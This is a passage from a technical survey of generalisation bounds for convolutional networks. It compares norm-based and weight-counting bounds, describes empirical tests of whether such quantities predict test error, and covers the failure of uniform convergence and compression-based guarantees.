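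Lin and Zhang compared their bound with five earlier ones on the published weights of two MobileNets, and theirs was by far the smallest. But they used upper limits on the norms of the unrolled matrices instead of computing the norms, which favours their bound. If the limits overestimate the constants of ten layers by a factor of 2 each, the 2017 bound becomes 512 times larger and theirs only about five times larger. They also left out the dependence on n, so the comparison ranks the bounds but does not provide a guarantee.

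### Objections to counting weights

Ledent and colleagues object that bounds of this kind do not go to zero as the weights approach their initial values. This matters because one line of research attributes the success of large networks to how little training moves their weights. A bound suited to that explanation should be negligible when the weights have hardly moved, however many weights the network has.

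The objection is correct for Long and Sedghi's formula as stated above, which still contains W log λ when β is zero, but that formula applies only when B is at least about 5. For smaller B, every function in the class lies within B of the initial one, so Dudley's integral can stop at that scale and gives a bound of order B√(W/n). This bound goes to zero with β, since B = βλe^β.

However, the factor √W depends on the number of weights, so it remains even if training changes only one weight in each layer, whereas a norm of the change can be small in that case. Lin and Zhang's bound has no such limit, because it measures the size of the weights rather than their distance from initialisation. Ledent and colleagues also criticise it for depending on both the number of parameters and the spectral norms. The dependence on the number of parameters is built into the method, but the strong dependence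 on the spectral norms comes from replacing the logarithm with a square root.

Graf and colleagues raise two further objections to Long and Sedghi's theorem. First, it restricts the Lipschitz constants of the layers at initialisation, which is unnecessary if the cover is centred on the initial weights. Second, its proof relies on an asymptotic result that leaves both C and the minimum sample size unspecified, so the theorem cannot guarantee an error rate for any particular network.

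The second problem is easy to repair. Inserting the cover (3B/ε)^W into the version of Dudley's integral from the background section gives, for every n and every B of at least 1,

Rademacher complexity ≤ 12 √( W(1 + log(3B))/n ).

The margin bound contains twice this quantity. For the 368,640 weights of the identity example, even a B of 5 would require about 790 million training images to bring that term below 1. The generous constant 12 accounts for part of this requirement, but a constant of 1 would still require about 5.5 million images.

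*Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks* likewise describes parameter-counting bounds for convolutional networks as typically "vacuous by several orders of magnitude". They can still be smaller than the alternatives. Graf and colleagues compared bounds for two trained networks and found Lin and Zhang's among the smallest, although it was also vacuous.

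## Bounds from filter norms and patches, 2019 to 2021

Ledent and colleagues keep the norm-based form of the 2017 theorem but change the norm so that each filter counts once, no matter how many positions the layer applies it to. They published their 2019 preprint at the AAAI conference in 2021 as *Norm-Based Generalisation Bounds for Deep Multi-Class Convolutional Neural Networks*.

### A convolution as one linear function

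The 2017 proof measures the distance between two layers by adding up squared errors over all their outputs. Ledent and colleagues use the maximum distance instead, so two functions are within ε of each other only if no single output on the training data differs by more than ε. Their main tool is a theorem about linear functions that Tong Zhang proved in 2002. Take q data points of Euclidean length at most b, and all linear functions whose weight vector has length at most a. In the maximum distance,

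log N(ε) ≤ (36 a²b²/ε²) · log₂(8abq/ε + 6q + 1).

The number of weights does not appear at all, and the number of data points appears only inside the logarithm. A random projection makes this plausible. If we project the points and the weight vectors onto about (ab/ε)² log q random directions, it is likely that none of the q outputs changes by much more than ε, so a grid in this smaller space is enough. (This shortcut loses an extra logarithm, which Zhang's theorem avoids.)

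To apply the theorem, we have to write a convolutional layer as a single linear function. We join the weights of all its filters into one long vector. For every combination of image, patch and filter, we make a data point of the same length, with the patch in the positions of that filter's weights and zeros elsewhere. The dot product of the two vectors is the filter's output on that patch. For example, the filters (1, 2) and (3, −1) give the long vector (1, 2, 3, −1). The patch (5, 4) becomes two data points, (5, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5, 4), which give the outputs 13 and 11.

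Each weight now occurs once. The repetition is in the data points instead, and the bound grows only logarithmically with their number. With 50,000 images, 1,024 positions and 64 filters, there are about 3.3 billion data points. If ab/ε is 10, going from 50,000 points to 3.3 billion raises Zhang's bound from about 79,000 to 137,000.

The long vector's length is the Frobenius norm of the kernel. Ledent and colleagues also prove a version with a (2,1) norm, because the next layer takes all channels as input and so depends on the length of the error across channels. Suppose filter j has length a_j and an error of at most ε_j at every position. The error across channels is then at most the square root of Σ ε_j², and the logarithm of the covering number grows with Σ a_j²/ε_j². For a fixed total error ε, this second sum is smallest when ε_j² is proportional to a_j, and it then equals (Σ a_j)²/ε².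 For two filters of lengths 4 and 1, that is 25/ε², compared with 34/ε² if both have the same error.

The resulting bound for one layer is

log N(layer, ε) ≤ (64 a²b²/ε²) · log₂[(8ab/ε + 7) · c m n].

Here

- a is the limit on the (2,1) norm grouped by filter, which adds up the Euclidean lengths of the filters' changes from initialisation,
- b is the length of the longest patch in the layer's input, over all training images,
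- c is the number of filters, m the number of positions and n the number of training images,
- ε is the largest error allowed at any position of any training image, measured as a length across channels.

The constant rises from 36 to 64 because the proof reserves a quarter of the allowed error. This reserve is necessary because the division of the total a among the filters is not known in advance.

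### Two layers

The simplest network in the paper has one convolutional layer, followed by ReLU, pooling and a dense layer that computes the class scores. Let w be the number of positions left after pooling. ReLU and max-pooling never increase the largest error in a filter's output, even when the pooling windows overlap. If the error is at most ε at each of the w positions, the error vector has Euclidean norm at most √w · ε. If each class's weight vector has norm at most a\*, each score therefore changes by at most a\*√w · ε.

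To cover the dense layer, we also need a limit on the length of its inputs. The 2017 proof gets one by multiplying the length of the image by the first layer's Lipschitz constant. Ledent and colleagues instead measure the lengths of the activations on the training images and let b₁ be any upper bound on them. New images may produce longer activations, so the proof penalises these by taking the loss to be the larger of the usual ramp loss and a second ramp, which is zero for activations up to length b₁ and reaches 1 at 2b₁. The second ramp is zero on every training image, so it leaves the training loss unchanged.

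Let B₀ be the length of the longest patch in any image, a₁ the (2,1) distance of the filters from initialisation, and a₂ the Frobenius distance of the dense layer. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + C R log(n) √(log₂(n²D))/√n + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)),

where R^(2/3) = [B₀ a₁ √w · max(1/b₁, a\*/γ)]^(2/3) + [b₁ a₂/γ]^(2/3).

C is a universal constant, and D combines the norms with the sizes of the layers. (The published statement has no √w next to 1/b₁, but the multi-layer theorem includes it.) The first bracket comes from the convolution. An error in the convolution can change the scores, which matters relative to γ, or the length of the activations, which matters relative to b₁. The more sensitive of the two determines the maximum. The bound uses the measured b₁ in place of the Lipschitz constant of the convolution.

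### Many layers

For L layers, let B_i be the length of the longest patch that enters layer i + 1, measured over the training images, and set B_L = γ. Let w_i be the number of positions after pooling in layer i, and a_i the (2,1) distance of its filters from initialisation. The complexity term is of order R/√n, up to logarithms, where R^(2/3) is the sum of T_i^(2/3) over all layers. For every layer but the last,

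T_i = B_{i−1} · a_i · √w_i · max over j ≥ i of (s′_{i+1} ⋯ s′_j)/B_j.

For the last layer, T_L is B_{L−1}/γ times the Frobenius distance of its weights from initialisation. s′_j is at most layer j's Lipschitz constant s_j. It can be smaller because max-pooling passes on only one value per window, so the proof can delete the other rows of the unrolled matrix. The maximum over j is there because an error in layer i can push the activations of any later layer over their limit, or reduce the margin.

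Unlike the 2017 bound, the new bound multiplies each layer's norm by the constants of only the layers after it. In a ten-layer network whose layers all have constant 2, the 2017 bound multiplies the norm of the fifth layer by the constants of all nine other layers, 2⁹ = 512. The new bound replaces the four earlier constants with the measured patch length and keeps 2⁵ = 32 for the five later ones. For the first layer, the product is still 2⁹, since all nine other layers come after it.

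The norms shrink much more. With an input of length 1, the earlier layer of 64 orthogonal filters of length 1 on a 32 × 32 image contributes 65,536 to the 2017 bound. In the new bound, the filters contribute 64 and √w contributes 32. If the brightness is spread evenly over the image, a 3 × 3 patch has 3/32 of the image's length, so the layer contributes 64 · 32 · 3/32 = 192, a reduction by a factor of 341. If all the brightness is in one patch, the reduction is only by a factor of 32. Pooling over 2 × 2 windows after the layer also halves its contribution.

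The constants offset some of this gain. With explicit constants, the complexity term contains the factor 1,536, and for 50,000 images and a widest layer of 65,536 values, the term is more than 400 times R. The corresponding factor for the 2017 bound is 41. If the reference weights are zero, T_L alone is at least 0.7 for any network that reaches margin γ on some training image, so the new bound is at least 300 and therefore vacuous.

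Ledent and colleagues also give a simpler version that uses the full product of Lipschitz constants. If we apply it to the identity example from the previous section, treating all ten layers alike and leaving out pooling, constants and logarithms, we get these values.

| Bound | Margin 1 | Largest possible margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 bound on the unrolled matrices | 5 × 10²⁰ | 380 |
| Ledent and colleagues, simpler version | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 12 |
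| Long and Sedghi, as stated | 69 | 66 |
| Long and Sedghi, with (1 + β/L)^L kept | 19 | 7 |

Using filter norms improves the 2017 bound by a factor of 32 in both columns. At margin 1 this factor is small compared with the product of Lipschitz constants, but at the largest possible margin the norm-based bound is competitive with the bound from counting weights.

Ledent and colleagues used artificial data to test how the bound depends on input size. They generated sequences of 1,000 or 4,000 digits, hid short signature patterns in them, and trained a two-layer network with 50 filters to tell which group of signatures was in the majority. They then divided the margins by the main term of each bound. The longer sequences changed the normalised margins a great deal under the 2017 bound but only mildly to moderately under the new one, in line with the small change in test accuracy. The set-up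 suits the new bound because the network pools over the whole sequence, which makes √w equal to 1, whereas an ordinary image classifier keeps many positions in its early layers.

### The number of classes

The 2017 bound depends explicitly on the number of classes only through a logarithm, but it also depends on it implicitly through the (2,1) norm of the last layer. If each of K classes has a weight vector of length a, this norm is Ka, while the Frobenius norm in the new bound is √K · a. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the two norms are 1,000a and about 32a. If training instead limits the Frobenius norm of the whole last layer, as is common for linear classifiers, the new bound depends on K only through logarithms, while the 2017 bound can still grow like √K.

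The improvement comes from measuring the distance between score vectors by the largest difference in any class score. A margin changes by at most twice that difference, so the cover only has to control each score separately, without summing errors over the classes. In the construction with one long weight vector, extra classes count as extra data points, whose number appears only inside the logarithm. For the same reason, the terms for earlier layers contain the length of the longest class vector instead of the last layer's spectral norm, which can be √K times as large when the K class vectors point in similar directions.

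Ledent and colleagues argue that when the class vectors have equal length, √K is the best possible dependence on the number of classes K, unless the dependence on the number of examples n also changes. A bound of order √(K/n) becomes useful only when there are more examples than classes, and a bound that grew more slowly with K would imply good classifiers for classes with no training examples. They also prove that random weights nearly always give class vectors of similar length when K is large. Training could still make the lengths very unequal, which would reduce the difference between the two norms.

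### Measured constants in place of worst-case ones

The limit on the activations in the two-layer proof is a simple case of loss augmentation. Loss augmentation can also replace the remaining product of Lipschitz constants with quantities measured on the training data. A network's response to a small change near a given image depends on its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of one layer's values with respect to an earlier layer's. The spectral norm of the Jacobian is the local Lipschitz constant at that image, and it is often far below the product of the layers' constants.

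We cannot simply restrict the class to networks with small Jacobians on the training images, because the standard theorems require a class chosen before seeing the data. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, put the restriction into the loss:

augmented loss = 1 − (1 − loss) · (product of soft indicators).

Each soft indicator belongs to one measured quantity with a limit κ. It is 1 when the quantity is at most κ, 0 when it is at least 2κ, and falls linearly in between. The augmented loss is never below the original loss, and the two agree on the training data if every training image respects the limits. This gives the chain

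test loss ≤ augmented test loss ≤ augmented training loss + complexity = training loss + complexity.

The complexity term now refers to the augmented loss, which is constant wherever the Jacobians are too large. The hard part is showing that this loss has a moderate Lipschitz constant everywhere else. Wei and Ma do this by limiting the Jacobian between every pair of layers. They first tried limiting only the Jacobians of the loss with respect to each hidden layer, but this was not enough because each of these Jacobians is a product of many factors that vary with the hidden values. They count matrix multiplications and activations as separate layers, so a network with ten weight matrices has 19 layers and 190 limits.

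In the simplified theorem, σ is the largest norm of any of these Jacobians on the training data, and t is the largest length of any input or hidden layer. Both are at least 1. For a network with L weight matrices that classifies every training example with margin at least γ, the main term is of order

(σ/γ + L³σ²) · t · (1 + Σᵢ b_i^(2/3))^(3/2)/√n,

where b_i is the (2,1) norm of layer i grouped by output neuron. A second term adds up the absolute values of the weights. Depth enters as a power instead of an exponential. Recall the pairs of layers that cancel each other, each with constant 2. The Jacobian between any two layers there has norm at most 2, so for ten layers L³σ² is 4,000, which is worse than the product of 1,024. For 40 layers it is 256,000, while the product is about 10¹². The full theorem replaces L³σ² with sums over the individual Jacobians, which can be much smaller.

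Wei and Ma also penalised large Jacobians of the margin while training a 16-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The penalty reduced the test error from 10.44% to 8.25% without data augmentation, and from 5.98% to 5.46% with a low learning rate. The standard training recipe reached 4.43% without the penalty. The experiment therefore shows that Jacobians matter in weakened set-ups, but not that adding the penalty improves the standard recipe.

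The proof needs an activation function with a smooth derivative, so that Jacobians change gradually. The derivative of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, and a tiny change in the weights can switch a neuron on or off. For ReLU networks, the known remedy is to require that no neuron comes close to switching. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*, use this condition in a PAC-Bayesian proof for dense networks. On the training data, they require hidden-layer outputs and Jacobian rows to have small norms, Jacobians to have small spectral norms, and the input to every ReLU to stay away from zero. These conditions limit how much random noise in the weights can change the network. Their proof then extends the conditions to new data one at a time, since the conditions already established for the lower layers keep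 the next one stable under noise.

The resulting bound grows with the inverse of the smallest absolute value of any ReLU input, taken over all neurons and training images. This inverse can be very large. A layer with 65,536 neurons has about 3.3 billion ReLU inputs on 50,000 images. If their absolute values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and its inverse about three billion.

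Nagarajan and Kolter measured their bound on dense networks of width 40, trained on MNIST handwritten digits. Apart from the inverse ReLU inputs, its terms were mostly between 1 and 100 and grew with depth D like 1.57^D, compared with 2.15^D for the product of spectral norms. Over 28 layers, this difference amounts to a factor of about 6,700. The complete bound was orders of magnitude larger than the earlier ones at most depths, and was the smallest only at 28 layers. Ignoring the half of each layer's neurons that were closest to switching would have reduced the inverse-input term to about 100, but no theorem justifies this.

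Ledent and colleagues adapt the technique to convolutional networks with ReLU and max-pooling. They make the cover fine enough that, on every training image, a network and its approximation have the same active ReLUs and select the same entry in each pooling window. The local constants are then enough to control the error. The bound again grows with the inverse of a distance, either from a ReLU input to zero or between the two largest values in a pooling window.

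Their version allows some images to break the conditions if we count them as training errors. In the evenly spread example, counting 5% of the images as errors raises the smallest remaining distance in one layer to about 8 × 10⁻⁷. This reduces the inverse from three billion to 1.3 million, which is still far larger than the product of constants in many networks. For ReLU networks, loss augmentation therefore replaces a factor that grows exponentially with depth by one that depends on the least stable neuron.

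### Norms or parameters

If the limits are fixed in advance, the complexity term of the norm-based bound goes to zero as the distance from initialisation does. If the limits adapt to the trained network, a term of order √(1/n) or √(L/n) remains, depending on the version. In the identity example, suppose each layer's change has spectral norm 0.001 and the margin is 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the simpler norm-based bound is about 0.12, and the small-distance form of the weight-counting bound, B√(W/n), is about 0.27. If training had changed only one of the 64 filters in each layer, the norm-based bound would fall by a factor of 64 and the weight-counting bound by a factor of 8.

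Redundant weights also do not increase bounds based on filter norms. When a network is pruned to a smaller architecture, the norm-based bound is the same as for the smaller network, whereas a bound from counting weights, as Ledent and colleagues apply it, still depends on the size of the original. They give a similar example with image resolution. If every pixel is replaced by a 2 × 2 block with half its value, and the first layer's weights are treated the same way while its stride is doubled, the outputs, patch lengths and filter lengths stay the same, but the first layer has four times as many weights. This adds little to the weight count of a deep network, however. A first layer with three input channels and 64 filters of size 3 × 3 gains 5,184 weights, compared with the 368,640 of the identity example.

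The norm-based bound has these advantages, but it keeps the product of Lipschitz constants outside the logarithm. Ledent and colleagues argue that a bound cannot have these advantages and also move the product inside the logarithm, and they explain why with a linear function of W weights. Maurey's lemma approximates this function by an average of r draws. Ignoring signs, the number of different averages is the number of ways to divide r draws among W weights, which is the binomial coefficient C(r + W − 1, W − 1). Its logarithm is roughly r log W when r is much smaller than W and roughly W log r when r is much larger, so either r or W is always outside the logarithm.

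A 3 × 3 layer with 64 input and 64 output channels has W = 36,864 weights. With r = 100 draws, the logarithm is about 690, the norm-based estimate r log W is 1,051, and the weight-counting estimate W log r is about 170,000. With ten million draws, the logarithm is about 243,000, the norm-based estimate is 105 million, and the weight-counting estimate is 594,000. In a deep network, the required number of draws grows with the square of the product of Lipschitz constants, so the norm-based estimate grows with that squared product, while the weight-counting estimate grows only with its logarithm.

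Ledent and colleagues regard the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants as "more of a technicality" than the filter norms, because networks whose layers all have constant 1 are still a rich class, and clipping singular values towards 1 can improve accuracy. But in such a network without biases, no margin can exceed √2 times the length of the input. Clipping therefore reduces the product partly by shrinking the margins, and the bound depends on the ratio of the two.

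The trade-off between the two types of bound comes from two ways of estimating the size of the same cover, so other proofs may avoid it. We can already use the smaller estimate for each layer, and some later bounds lie between the two types.

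## Do these quantities predict test error? Tests from 2019 onward

Vacuous bounds are worth studying only if the quantities in them rise and fall with the generalisation gap. Long and Sedghi found such a trend in one family of networks. Larger studies have mostly found the opposite for products of Lipschitz constants.

### Ten thousand convolutional networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) varied seven training choices: batch size, learning rate, optimiser, depth, width, weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) and dropout (switching off random neurons during training). Three values for each gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Including repeated runs and networks trained on SVHN, a data set of house-number photographs, they trained more than 10,000.

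They stopped every run at about the same training loss, because otherwise the loss itself would have predicted the generalisation gap. They merged the batch normalisation into the convolutions before measuring anything. They computed the layers' spectral norms with the Fourier method of Sedghi and colleagues rather than from the reshaped kernel.

They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs where the network with the larger value also had the larger gap, minus the share where it had the smaller gap. τ runs from −1 to 1, and random ordering scores 0 on average. A measure can score well on τ just by tracking one influential choice such as depth, so they also computed τ within groups of networks that differ in only one choice, and averaged the results over all seven choices to get Ψ. A measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth and randomly otherwise would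 have τ = 0.36 but Ψ = 0.11.

The table gives the CIFAR-10 scores. The first three columns compare networks that differ only in the choice named.

| Measure | Depth | Learning rate | Dropout | Overall τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.91 | −0.72 | −0.72 | −0.56 | −0.48 |
| Product divided by margin | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.78 | −0.57 | −0.46 |
| Full spectral bound | −0.91 | −0.72 | −0.85 | −0.58 | −0.51 |
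| Frobenius distance from initialisation | 0.53 | −0.72 | −0.83 | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Spectral distance from initialisation | 0.74 | −0.57 | −0.84 | −0.11 | −0.26 |
| Number of weights | −0.91 | 0 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Path norm | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap with added noise | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

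The product of spectral norms puts 22% of pairs in the right order, so reversing its ranking would do much better. Depth explains much of this, because deeper networks had smaller gaps in this experiment, while a product over more layers is usually larger. Taking the L-th root of the product and multiplying by L changes the depth score from −0.91 to 0.91, but doesn't change the scores for the other six choices, which are all negative. Dividing by the margin, which worked well for Bartlett and colleagues on true and random labels, makes almost no difference here.

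The full spectral bound in the table is a version Pitas and colleagues derived for convolutions in 2017. It uses the Frobenius norms of the kernels, so it does not count a filter once for every position where it is applied. This helps little in ranking networks if the product of the layers' spectral norms still dominates the bound.

Distance from initialisation is also a poor predictor. The spectral version, which is closely related to Long and Sedghi's β, has the wrong sign for every choice except depth. Jiang and colleagues did not score the product Wβ that Long and Sedghi plotted. They found that the plain Frobenius norm of the weights has a slightly positive Ψ of 0.05, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks generalise because they stay near their initial weights.

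A likely reason for the negative scores is that higher learning rates and stronger dropout tend to reduce the gap while making the norms larger. The larger norms would then be a by-product of training choices that help for other reasons. This is compatible with the clipping experiments of Sedghi and colleagues, where smaller constants improved test error, because clipping changes the constants directly without changing the other training choices. Graf and colleagues also constrained the norms directly in 2022.

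The two successful measures in the table are the path norm and sharpness. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output, adds up the products over all paths and takes the square root. Unlike a product of layer norms, it is small when the large weights of one layer do not connect to the large weights of the next. Sharpness measures how little the weights have to change before the training error reaches 10%. The best version uses the most damaging change, measured relative to the size of each weight. Its Ψ of 0.52 is higher than the Ψ of the true gap with random noise of two percentage points added. On SVHN it again scored 0.52, while the product of spectral norms scored −0.40.

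But when Jiang and colleagues put the relative sharpness into a PAC-Bayesian generalisation bound, Ψ fell to −0.06. Later evidence on sharpness itself is also mixed. *Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2025) cites several studies in which the usual measures correlate weakly with generalisation on modern architectures, and proposes a replacement based on how evenly the curvature of the loss is spread over directions.

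### Averages, worst cases and fragile measures

An average such as Ψ can hide complete failures. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue that a theory should be judged by its worst case within the range it claims to cover. They compared pairs of settings that differ in one respect (learning rate, depth, width, training set size or data set), trained ten networks for each setting, and asked how often a measure predicted the wrong direction of change. They discarded pairs whose gaps differed by no more than sampling noise, which left 328 of the 4,000 width comparisons.

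Each of the 24 measures tested was wrong every time for at least one pair of settings. This criterion is harsh, since the worst of many comparisons will nearly always look bad, so the detailed results are more useful. Most measures correctly fell as the training set grew. No measure was reliable for changes in depth or width, though some PAC-Bayesian ones worked in a large share of cases. On average, products of spectral norms again did poorly and path norms did well. However, norm-based measures were the best group for changes in learning rate, where Jiang and colleagues had found strongly negative scores for the spectral product. Most of Jiang and colleagues' networks used dropout and the later ones did not, so the sign of a correlation can depend on which networks a study includes.

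Dziugaite and colleagues also explain why a norm can appear in a valid bound without causing good generalisation. Doubling all of a linear classifier's weights after training changes a bound based on its weight norm but leaves its error the same. The norm is informative only because the training algorithm keeps it small when the classes are well separated.

In *Position* (2025), Zhang and Louis tested how much a measure changes when the test error does not. They trained a 50-layer residual network on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, and kept training it after it had fitted every training image. With the Adam optimiser, the distance from initialisation kept growing in both Frobenius and spectral norm. With stochastic gradient descent and momentum, the Frobenius distance stayed level and the spectral distance fell slightly. Test error was similar in both cases. The path norm, which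 had done well in the older studies, was no more stable. With Adam, as they corrupted more of the labels, it rose at one learning rate and fell at another that differed by a factor of ten.

They also compared networks whose test errors differed by at most one to five percentage points, and calculated the factor by which each measure typically varied among them. After subtracting the variation due to random seeds, path norms and spectral distances still varied a lot. The number of parameters did not vary, but only because they made these comparisons within a single architecture.

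Part of the instability comes from normalisation layers. If one follows a convolution, multiplying the kernel by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. Zhang and Louis prove that, when a network's output does not depend on the scale of its weights, suitable schedules for the learning rate and weight decay can inflate the weights by any factor during training without changing the function at any step. Jiang and colleagues merged the normalisation into the convolutions, which removes this freedom, so rescaling cannot explain their negative scores.

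*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) includes products of spectral norms in its benchmark but computes them from flattened weight arrays. The norm of a flattened kernel can differ from the layer's true Lipschitz constant, so a correlation measured this way is not quite a test of Lipschitz constants.

### Bounds that grow with the training set

More training data should make a guarantee smaller. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that it can do the reverse. They trained dense networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, one example at a time, until the network classified 99% of the training images with a margin of at least 10. With n training images, the quantities changed roughly as follows:

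- The test error fell like 1/n^0.43.
- The Euclidean distance from initialisation grew at least like n^0.4.
- The product of spectral norms grew like n.
- The 2017 bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least like n^0.68, although both contain the factor 1/√n.

With ten times as many training images, the test error falls by a factor of 2.7, while the bounds rise by a factor of nearly 5. Larger margins in the bound did not remove this growth. Larger batches made the bounds behave better, so the growth depends on how the network was trained. These results are for dense networks, but nothing in the structure of a convolution obviously prevents the same growth in convolutional networks.

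Growth in the Lipschitz constants affects bounds from counting weights much less. If the product of constants grows like n, its logarithm grows only like log n, and a bound of order √(W log n/n) still shrinks. Even Long and Sedghi's published form, which contains β itself, would shrink like 1/n^0.3 if β grew like n^0.4. These bounds are still far too large, but like test error, they fall as data are added.

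### A case where uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the problem to uniform convergence, the requirement that a bound hold for every function in a class at once. They constructed a case in which even the smallest possible class gives a useless bound, so the usual defence of restricting the class to functions that training is likely to produce fails in that case.

It is a linear classifier for two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Each input has a few signal coordinates, equal to 2yu for a fixed vector u of length 1/√n, and D noise coordinates. The noise is Gaussian with variance 32/D per coordinate, so its squared length is about 32. Training takes one gradient step from zero, which sets the weights to the sum of all training inputs multiplied by their labels. We can then work out the score times the label, which is positive for a correct prediction:

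- The signal contributes exactly 4 on every input.
- On a training input, the noise contributes about 32 more, because the weights contain that input's own noise. The total is about 36.
- On a new input, the noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in the input. With D = 1,000n, its contribution has a standard deviation of about 1, so the total is nearly always positive.
- On a training input with the sign of its noise reversed, the total is about 4 − 32 = −28.

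The classifier therefore makes almost no errors on new data, but misclassifies every example in the reversed copy of its training set. Since Gaussian noise is symmetric, the reversed set is as likely as the original. A uniform bound has to cover this classifier on the reversed set, where the test error is almost 0 and the error on the set is 100%, so the bound must be close to 1.

Allowing such a bound to fail on a small share δ of data sets does not help, because the excluded data sets have to be the same for all classifiers and every data set is the reversed copy of another. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that for large enough D the true gap is at most ε, while the tightest two-sided uniform bound is at least 1 − ε, even when the class contains only classifiers that training produces, all with small test error.

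They found the same effect in a trained ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons. The two classes were points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. The test error fell as they added data, up to about 65,000 examples. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, the network misclassified them all. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale, with tiny distortions around the training points that hardly affect predictions on new data.

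The theorem covers two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training and test error in both directions. All the covering-number bounds in the earlier sections are two-sided. Nagarajan and Kolter show that the usual PAC-Bayesian bounds also fail on their example. They do not rule out one-sided bounds, or uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. They also do not prove that uniform convergence fails for convolutional networks on photographs, where nobody can write down the distribution of the data. The growth of the bounds on MNIST may reflect such a failure, but loose proofs could also cause it.

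*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for a problem to be learnable, as a classical theorem states, and still fail to explain how one particular algorithm generalises on one particular distribution.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy gave a more constructive reply in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2020). They apply uniform convergence to a simpler surrogate and separately bound the difference between the surrogate and the trained classifier. In the linear example, the natural surrogate has the noise weights set to zero. This surrogate agrees with the trained classifier on nearly all new inputs, and it has only a few parameters, so a standard bound works well. For a real network, it is difficult to find a surrogate and prove that the two agree on new data.

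### What the worst-case lower bounds show

The product of spectral norms remains in the theorems even though it predicts little about test error. Bartlett and colleagues proved that some classes of networks have a Rademacher complexity that grows with the product, so no proof can remove it for all networks at once.

A very small network shows why. Suppose it has L layers with one neuron each, the weight in layer i has absolute value at most s_i, and every input is the same positive number B. The network then multiplies its input by a number a, whose absolute value is at most S = s₁⋯s_L. To match n random signs as well as possible, we choose a = S if there are more pluses and a = −S if there are more minuses. The Rademacher complexity is therefore about 0.8 · S · B/√n, which is proportional to S.

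Nong and Ledent reply that lower bounds of this kind reflect the scale of the output more than the richness of the class. In the small example, the networks produce only two distinct classifiers, one that puts every positive input in the first class and one that puts every positive input in the second. Increasing S makes the scores larger but adds no new classifiers. With the ramp loss, which never exceeds 1, the complexity stays of order 1/√n however large S becomes, because the losses still depend on a single number.

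Weight-counting bounds can confine the product to a logarithm without contradicting the lower bound, because they apply to a bounded loss and the lower bound applies to the raw scores. Nong and Ledent point out that the lower bounds do not settle what happens with a bounded loss or with layers whose spectral norms are close to 1, which are the cases that matter for image classifiers. The product may therefore be avoidable in practice, although a proof for a rich class of deep networks still has to control how errors pass from layer to layer.

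According to Zhang and Louis, Gastpar and colleagues (2023) showed that no bound can be uniformly tight for networks with far more parameters than data. A tight bound therefore requires some assumption about the data or the training algorithm.

### Guarantees without a Lipschitz product

The guarantees that do fall below 100% for practical image classifiers avoid covering a continuous class of weights. One approach is to compress the network. Suppose we fix a file format for networks before seeing the data, and a trained network fits into a file of b bits. We can repeat the argument for finite classes from the background section, but give each file a share 2^(−b) of the permitted failure probability δ. (The format must mark where a file ends, so that the shares add up to at most 1.) With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in this format then satisfies

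test error ≤ training error + √( (b log 2 + log(1/δ))/(2n) ).

For 50,000 images and δ = 0.01, a file of 10,000 bits adds 26 percentage points to the training error, and one of 100,000 bits adds 83. Storing the 11 million weights of an 18-layer residual network at 32 bits each takes 352 million bits. That would add about 4,900 percentage points, so the network has to be compressed drastically for the bound to be useful.

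The bound contains no Lipschitz constant because there is no approximation error to pass through the layers. We run the compressed network on the training set and count its mistakes, so any damage from rounding the weights shows up in the training error.

The guarantee therefore applies to the compressed network, not to the original. Zhou and colleagues used this approach for ImageNet classifiers in 2019, and Lotfi and colleagues obtained much tighter bounds in 2022 by restricting training to a low-dimensional set of weights and rounding the result. Both use PAC-Bayesian versions of the formula above, which replace the file length with a Kullback–Leibler divergence from a prior.

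Zhang and Louis object that a tight bound of this type may explain little. When they broke down the bound of Lotfi and colleagues, the training error of the rounded network was large and grew with the number of examples, following its test error closely. The divergence hardly changed with the amount of data on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. So most of the bound's numerical value came from directly measuring the errors of this compressed network. This is a fair criticism of the bound as an explanation of why the original network generalises. The bound still behaves well as a guarantee, because with a constant divergence its penalty shrinks like 1/√n, unlike the norm-based bounds on MNIST.

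The other approach uses a data-dependent prior. We train a first network on part of the data, centre the prior on it, and compute the guarantee from the remaining data. The divergence then measures only how far the final network is from the first, which can be a short distance even if both are far from the initial weights. This approach also needs no Lipschitz product, because we can estimate the randomised network's error by sampling its weights and running it. The guarantee usually applies to a random network drawn from around the trained one.

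In the extreme case, we do no further training after the first part, and the remaining data serve as an ordinary test set for one fixed function. With 10,000 test images and δ = 0.01, the true error is then at most 1.5 percentage points above the measured one. No bound in the earlier sections is nearly as tight. Dziugaite and colleagues note that such a test gives a sharp estimate but is "essentially silent" as a theory, since it does not explain why the error is low or how it would change with a different depth or training set.

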